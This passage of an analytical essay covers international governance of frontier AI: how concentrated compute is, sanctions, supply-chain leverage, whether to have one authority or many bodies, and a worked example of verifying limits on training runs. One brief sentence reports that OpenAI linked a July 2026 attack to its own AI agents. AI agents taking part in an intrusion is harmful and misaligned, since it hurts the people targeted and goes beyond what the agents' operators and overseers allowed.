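In AI, a legislature uses power by design when it requires companies to report dangerous incidents. A company's engineers use pragmatic power when they decide whether a strange event in a test counts as one. Framing can influence decisions even earlier. Chatham House, a research institute in London, notes that opponents of a slowdown often invoke the race between the United States and China. An official who accepts that framing may reject a pause before anyone has examined the risk.

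### How concentrated frontier AI is

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters Epoch AI had identified, and China about 15%. These shares are rough because the list covered only a minority of the world's AI computing power, and nobody has a complete count.

Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for the year, 77% more than in 2025. Most of it goes into data centres and their equipment. Chatham House puts private AI investment in the United States at $110 billion and China's AI investment in 2025 at $98 billion. The Chinese figure is not limited to private money, so the gap in private investment is probably wider than $12 billion. Together, the two countries invest more in AI than the rest of the world.

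American companies also have the strongest models. In late September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, with a score of 58. Open-weight models from three Chinese companies scored between 44 and 46, according to figures cited that month by Xiaomi, one of the three. No other country had a model close to the top of those lists. Universities released most machine-learning models in 2014, but by 2022 all but three of the dozens of significant new ones came from industry, according to Just Security, an online law journal.

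CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a report from a Brussels research centre, argues that private power is less secure than this suggests. It accepts that a few mostly American firms dominate frontier models, but describes more competition in the rest of the industry and says AI could become a commodity. Amazon and Microsoft supported the project, though CERRE says they bear no responsibility for its contents. Cheaper models would help customers but would not give other countries any control over the most capable systems, the ones that matter for catastrophic risk.

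### Participation, monitoring and sanctions

Before the EU adopted its AI Act, Just Security described a mismatch in which those with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it, and those with the most interest have the least leverage. International organisations add to the mismatch because their members are states. Companies that make some of the most important decisions have no formal seat, though they can work through their own governments, while small countries have seats but no developers to regulate.

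Many poorer countries also put access to AI ahead of restrictions on it. This is reasonable for a government that needs chips and models from abroad, since a supplier might retaliate if it pushed for restrictions. Such a country bears part of the global risk but has a reason to stay silent about it, even where it has a vote.

Monitoring suffers because regulators lack the equipment and staff to test the largest models independently. Chatham House reports that the EU allocated €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, a sum that the four American companies would spend in less than a day. Britain's institute began with £100 million for two years. Most regulators therefore rely on developers' reports or on access that developers grant voluntarily. An AI regulator may have to build its case from evidence that the accused company chose to keep, whereas in Castellón both farmers and guards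 could accuse a water thief.

The strength of a sanction depends on what the regulator can withhold. Suppose a safety rule would cost a company 2% of its worldwide profit. A country that supplies 0.5% of that profit cannot enforce the rule by threatening to close its market, because the company would lose less by leaving. The EU might supply 20%, which could make the threat work. But closing even a large market hurts the domestic firms that depend on the company's product, and the company knows this, so it may doubt the threat.

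Powerful actors can also choose the forum likely to set the weakest rules. The UN usually proceeds by consensus, so a government that wants weak rules has reason to send a subject there and then agree to very little. Companies that dislike a US state law can ask the federal government to override it. France and Germany lobbied to weaken the EU AI Act's requirements for the models that other products depend on. McGinnis saw it as an advantage that people can appeal to another level when one is deadlocked, but this also helps whoever has the resources to keep appealing.

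### Whether a small number helps

The usual reply is that concentration should make agreement easier, because a few developers can negotiate directly and each would notice if another broke a promise. CERRE agrees that governments can monitor a few companies more easily than many. The ozone treaty benefited from having few major producers, and LaCroix and Mohseni found more cooperation in small groups.

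A small group can more easily reach an agreement and check that members follow it, but the agreement may still be lax. Even a well-run herders' association would allow an extra cow if outsiders bore most of the damage. Five AI developers who trusted one another completely could agree to skip a costly precaution for the same reason. Including outsiders would make the negotiation harder, but without them the group has little reason to choose the safer option.

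Small groups can also stay deadlocked when each member has a veto. The consent of the United States and China matters most, yet Chatham House considers an enforceable agreement between them politically untenable at present. The US government can regulate its own companies without a treaty but has preferred to shield them. China will not let outsiders examine confidential models and training. The incident channel the two countries announced in September 2026 is a useful start, but it does not require either country to accept inspections.

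A few powerful companies can also gain too much influence over the government that regulates them. Breaking them up would reduce this influence, as China did when it forced changes on its technology companies between 2020 and 2023. But having more developers could increase the number of dangerous projects and the chance that one developer is careless. Competition policy can therefore reduce the risk of abuse of power but increase the risk of an accident, unless regulators can supervise the additional developers.

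### Remedies, and whom they help

*Payments* work for participants who want to cooperate but cannot afford to, as the Multilateral Fund did for poorer countries under the ozone treaty. They could fund secure laboratories, trained inspectors or protection for hospitals in countries that lack them. They are unlikely to change the behaviour of a leading developer, because nobody could match what it expects to earn. Large payments for giving up dangerous projects might even tempt others to start some.

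A *club* gives its members benefits that it withholds from outsiders, so whoever controls the benefits can set conditions for receiving them. The American-led Pax Silica, a grouping focused on the AI and chip supply chain, rests on shared economic and security interests. It could make safety standards a condition of access to chips, and countries that need the chips would have a reason to accept. However, the United States would have to want those standards and could exempt itself, so a club is better at spreading its strongest member's rules than at restraining that member.

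*Control of supply chains* is the most forceful of these tools because training AI models requires advanced chips. Few companies can make them, and the most advanced production depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. The United States has used this dependence to limit China's access. The Netherlands or Taiwan could in principle put conditions on American companies, but both rely on the United States for security. Each use also gives the target a reason to develop its own supply. The tool works best when a strong country uses it against a rival that cannot yet replace the lost supply.

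*Coalitions of middle powers* are groups of countries with economic weight but no leading role in frontier AI, such as Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore. CERRE recommends that the EU join with such countries to offer an alternative to the American and Chinese approaches, with moderate regulation and more competition. If ten countries each supplied 0.5% of a company's profit, together they could threaten 5% of it, which would make it worthwhile for the company to obey a rule that cost it 2%. The threat would fail if enough members backed out to keep their access to the company's products.

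Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025), in *Pragmatic pluralism*, see the ability to bring rivals together as another source of influence. They analysed 327 policy documents from four international bodies and found that all four had the same ten priorities but different methods. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations works with American, Chinese and Indian initiatives at once so that none dominates. The African Union is building its own institutions so that it can help write global rules as well as follow them.

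These efforts help countries govern the AI they use, but policy documents are weak evidence of power over those who build it. Turobov and colleagues also stress that the economies in one of the four bodies, Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation, account for 62% of world output. That figure includes the United States and China, so it greatly overstates the weight of the other countries.

*Homophily and wealth inequality shape mitigation behavior in coupled social-climate models* (2025) offers some theoretical support for coalitions of weaker countries. Poor countries that influence mainly one another can break away from the rich group's "business as usual" and often prevent an environmental collapse. The result assumes that the poor countries have the resources to do so. For AI, that assumption is plausible when weaker countries are protecting their own networks and hospitals, but much less plausible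 when they are trying to stop a developer in another country.

### If the strongest actor prefers no rules

The American government and a few American companies together hold the most power in AI, and they do not always want the same thing. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026, Reuters reported, while the White House settled for a voluntary accord. Just Security warns that large companies may support regulation partly because it raises costs for smaller competitors. Their proposals therefore deserve careful reading, but a rule that suits a large company can still make people safer.

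If the US government continues to prefer no binding rules, other governments can still set conditions for products sold in their own markets, strengthen their defences and collect evidence without anyone's permission. Hugging Face detected the July 2026 attack before OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents, and scientists in South Korea and Japan helped trace illegal CFC-11 to eastern China. A network of likely victims could share reports of AI intrusions even if developers refused to join. However, this kind of monitoring can detect a failure only after its effects have spread outside the laboratory.

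American preferences could also change. Chatham House thinks serious international governance may emerge only after a crisis, once doing nothing is clearly worse than cooperating. Governments that have already drafted rules and trained inspectors could then act faster. But a plan that depends on a crisis fails if the first crisis is the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

Foreign governments currently have no direct way to stop a dangerous test in an American data centre if Washington allows it. They can threaten to close their markets or withhold equipment, but carrying out either threat takes time and hurts their own countries. A test can end in days, and a company that never plans to sell the system abroad has less to lose from closed markets.

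## One international authority, many bodies, or a mixture

On 21 September 2026, leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to explore creating an international institution for AI. A strong enough institution could let other governments act on a dangerous test in an American data centre, which they currently cannot do directly. Others who want better AI governance think a single authority would be slow and brittle, and would rather connect existing bodies. This disagreement is largely about how international institutions behave, so the history of nuclear inspections, trade, ozone and the internet is useful evidence.

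### The case for many bodies

In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue for a "network of networks" and call attempts to consolidate AI governance premature. They reason that a network can keep working when one part fails, as the internet does when a cable breaks. The main example in their paper for the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, is of international bodies that built on each other's work although nobody was in charge of them all. It began in 2016, when Japan proposed that the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, study AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, turned the project into a set of principles in 2019, which became the basis for a declaration by the G20, a larger group of major economies. In 2023 the G7 agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Another 49 governments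 later supported the code, and the OECD built a system for companies to report how they apply it.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) expects a regime complex of overlapping institutions and gives three reasons why it would suit AI:

- Assessing the science, setting standards, sharing the benefits and protecting collective security are different tasks, so different institutions can take them on.
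- Membership can vary. Some subjects need every country, while others need a small group that agrees or has the relevant technology.
- Governments can begin with voluntary agreements instead of waiting years for a treaty.

The same paper acknowledges two drawbacks. Without coordination, the institutions may contradict one another or leave gaps, and a dissatisfied government can turn to another institution or set up a rival one. The paper cites cyberspace as a warning, because disagreement among the major powers has badly fragmented governance there.

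*AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) uses internet security as a model for governing AI. In 1988 a self-copying program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet, and the response was uncoordinated. An emergency response centre opened afterwards but never became a world authority. Companies, universities and governments formed their own teams, and in 1990 a forum called FIRST began connecting them across borders. Komaitis wants countries to follow this pattern by building their own capacity to test AI and then agreeing on common methods, so that results from London and Nairobi can be compared. He fears that governments will otherwise depend on AI companies for the evidence needed to regulate those companies.

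### The case for a stronger centre

In 2023 the OpenAI founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an authority that could inspect the most capable AI systems. They modelled it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, supported the idea. In September 2025 more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates, called for an international agreement on "red lines" for AI, with robust enforcement by the end of 2026. They did not say what the lines should be. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* judged that American opposition made concrete results unlikely.

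The September 2026 appeal, led by President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway, went further in one respect, because serving heads of government signed it. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
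2. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The 22 original signatories included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and Spain. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the appeal is not binding and does not define the thresholds. The appeal also does not ask developers to slow down. According to Komaitis, more than 30 countries had signed by mid-October. He considers the testing requirements essential but has doubts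 about the new institution.

Some proposals would give the centre much more power. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, compare three options governments could deliberately choose. Under non-proliferation, states that have the technology keep it from spreading and agree on how to use it. Under verified limits, inspectors supervise AI development in every country. Under an international monopoly, one organisation controls the most advanced AI. A monopoly needs less intrusive monitoring, since inspectors only have to check whether anyone else is building such systems. However, governments would give up some sovereignty. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is too early to say which option is most feasible.

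*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) found that a central body has more political power than many separate ones and is cheaper to take part in, which helps poor countries and campaign groups that cannot afford to send people to dozens of meetings. But a central body is also slow to set up and hard to change, and a badly designed one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation".

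### Speed of response

Within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, governments had produced the G7 code, obtained a set of commitments from American companies and issued a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, by contrast, took three years to negotiate and another eight to come into force. Negotiations also slow as more countries join. Cihon and colleagues note that 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% tariff cut in 1947, while 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut in the round that began in 1986.

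However, the quick agreements on AI were all voluntary, and none required OpenAI to stop its tests before the July 2026 breach. A central body may also act quickly once it exists, as the ozone treaty's members do when they vote to speed up a phase-out. Speed is therefore a good reason to use existing bodies now, but a weak argument against building a stronger one later.

cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports a different objection from Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group in Berlin. He says that a world agreement would take years while companies carried on, and that the EU and the United States could act sooner by enforcing the laws they already have, including those against hacking. This would reach most of the leading developers, but only if Washington wanted to do it.

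### Choosing the mildest forum

When several bodies cover one subject, governments can take an issue to whichever body suits them, a practice called forum shopping. Rich countries did this with intellectual property. They resisted efforts to address it in a UN trade body where developing countries were pressing their case, moved it to a specialist agency, and then to what became the World Trade Organization (WTO). The United States has led most successful moves of this kind.

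Campaigners can also switch forums to get stricter rules. The treaty that bans landmines came from a separate forum after talks in the usual one had stalled. In AI, though, the strongest actors are the most able to switch forums.

Governments are already choosing between forums for AI. Stubb would prefer an agency inside the UN, but enikos.gr's *AI* reports that he left the question open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because the UN was involved. Britain wants to develop standards through the G20, which it chairs in 2027, according to ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026). A single authority would end this competition between forums only if the powerful countries joined it and stayed.

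### Many members or strict rules

Strict rules deter the countries that have the most to lose from them. Negotiators limited the legal duties in the Paris Agreement so that an American president could join without the Senate's approval, and the United States left anyway. A central AI authority could likewise include every country but have little to enforce, or have strong powers only over countries with no frontier developers.

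The trade and ozone regimes are partial exceptions. Both gained members and stricter rules over time, and the ozone treaty's trade ban made it expensive to stay out. Cihon and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a critical mass of countries and dividing the agreement into separate modules, so that a government can accept one limit without accepting them all. The WTO grew from an earlier agreement and many regional deals, though this took decades and had American support.

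### Checking that countries comply

Nuclear safeguards are the obvious precedent, and Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA. The agency's inspectors visit declared nuclear sites and check the material there against each country's accounts. Iraq accepted these inspections but ran a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then gained wider powers, but only in countries that agreed to them. In 1992 its inspectors found evidence that North Korea's declaration was false. They reported the case to the UN Security Council, but North Korea later left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006.

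The agency's inspectors did their job in North Korea, but nobody made the government comply. The agency has also used its methods mostly on regional powers. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that great powers have not accepted similarly intrusive checks. The researchers found no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Secrecy makes inspection harder for AI. An inspector can count shells without making them less useful, but a digital weapon may be worthless once outsiders have examined it. Counting AI chips would reveal less than examining the weapon itself.

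Internet governance offers little help with verification, because networks mostly follow the internet's technical standards without outside enforcement. A network that ignores the standards cuts itself off, whereas a developer who breaks a limit on dangerous training may gain an advantage. Internet governance is therefore a good model for agreeing on common testing methods, but a poor one for limiting dangerous training.

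### Who could capture it

A central authority gives lobbyists one place to go. Cihon and colleagues cite undue corporate influence at the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. Spreading authority among many bodies does not remove the problem, because only large companies and countries can send people to every meeting.

Both sides of the debate also have ties to AI companies. Meta and Microsoft give money to Brookings, and Facebook, Google and Microsoft give money to the European institute that worked on the same paper. Both institutes say donors did not influence it. The best-known proposal for an inspecting authority came from the founders of OpenAI. These ties are a reason to ask who would appoint the staff and pay for the tests under each design, though they don't refute either argument.

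### When the centre is wrong

The ozone treaty also encouraged companies to replace ozone-destroying gases with hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments took nearly three decades to agree to phase those down. Cihon and colleagues treat this as a failure of fragmentation, because no authority could reconcile the ozone and climate agreements. It also shows a risk of successful central bodies, because the treaty was so effective at its own task that the whole world adopted the same flawed substitute.

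Cihon and colleagues add that a decentralised system fails completely only if all its parts fail at once. That is a fair argument about institutions that set standards or do research, but it does not hold for weakest-link dangers. For those, a central limit is safer, provided outsiders can challenge it. Expiry dates and regular renegotiation would make a mistaken rule easier to remove.

### Mixed designs

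The evidence favours a centre for some tasks and many bodies for others. A mixed design would centralise three functions:

- *Limits on the most dangerous activities*, because one breach could harm every country.
- *Verification of those limits*, because each government needs to believe reports about its rivals.
- *Emergency response*, because an AI agent can cross borders before officials have worked out whom to call.

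National and regional bodies would keep responsibility for the rest, including product rules, compensation, privacy and most testing. A Kenyan regulator knows more than a world agency about how Kenyan hospitals use AI, and its mistakes would mostly affect Kenya.

Several recent proposals lean this way. At the Security Council in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. He also proposed shared verification and common tests for loss of control. On 9 November, governments and seven companies met in Paris. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that they agreed to build a common evaluation framework based on the existing network of AI institutes, put non-sensitive results in a public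 repository and strengthen incident alerts. Developers also promised to provide ways to interrupt their systems.

The main weakness of a mixture is that governments can accept the easy parts and postpone the central body, as the Paris text shows. Its signatories will only study a special mechanism for cooperation. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French presidency's statement gave no timetable or penalties.

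A mixed design resembles Ostrom's nested enterprises. The Philippine irrigation societies ran their own affairs but jointly rebuilt the dam they shared. A single authority would take rule-making away from the smaller units, while a loose network would have no upper layer able to bind them. Nesting keeps both layers and gives each the tasks that match its size. The comparison is limited because the societies joined to get water they needed, whereas an AI authority would have to bind developers who might prefer to stay out.

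### Verifying a limit on large training runs

The following example is an illustration, not an existing proposal. Suppose governments agree that a developer needs permission for any training run of more than 10²⁷ operations, ten times California's threshold. An inspector can estimate the size of a run as

*chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds*

If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and the developer uses 40% of that capacity, about 290,000 chips would reach the limit in 100 days. Inspectors need usage records as well as a chip count. If they know only that the developer used between 30% and 50% of the chips' capacity, their estimate runs from 7.5 × 10²⁶ to 1.25 × 10²⁷ operations, so they can't tell whether the developer exceeded the limit.

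Suppose a company splits a run of 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations equally among data centres in three countries. Each site does 4 × 10²⁶, well below the limit.

| | One authority | Many bodies | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who measures?** | International inspectors | Each country's own institute | National institutes, with international spot checks |
| **Who is told?** | The authority, which informs its members | Whomever each institute chooses | A central office and, through it, all members |
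| **Who decides?** | The authority | Each government | The central office establishes the facts; a majority of members must approve a larger run |
| **Who can punish?** | The authority, if members carry out its orders | Each government, within its own borders | The home government first, then the members together |

*One authority* would see all three sites and could add up the figures. But a government could refuse to let the inspectors in, and if the authority used a faulty method, every country would rely on the same wrong number.

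With *many bodies*, each institute would find its part of the run legal. The institutes might discover the breach if they shared their records, but they wouldn't have to. Even if they discovered it, the three governments could disagree about whether it was one run or three, and the most lenient government could let its part continue.

In the *mixture*, institutes would report every run above 10²⁶ operations to the central office, which would connect the three parts. The office's inspectors would check one site in five at random, in case an institute was protecting a national company. If they chose each site independently, they would have about a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of checking at least one of the three. Any national regulator could pause the part of a run on its own territory, but only a majority of members, including countries without frontier developers, could approve a run above the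 limit.

The company's own government would be responsible for punishing it first. If that government did nothing within, say, 30 days, the other members would stop supplying the company with chips and cloud services. In an emergency, they could do so at once.

All three designs are weakest in the last row of the table. If the United States protected an American company, no inspector could force the company to stop, and few members would be able to cut off American suppliers. Under the mixture, the other governments would still learn about the run while it was under way and could prepare their defences, but only if American institutes reported it or American data centres admitted the inspectors.
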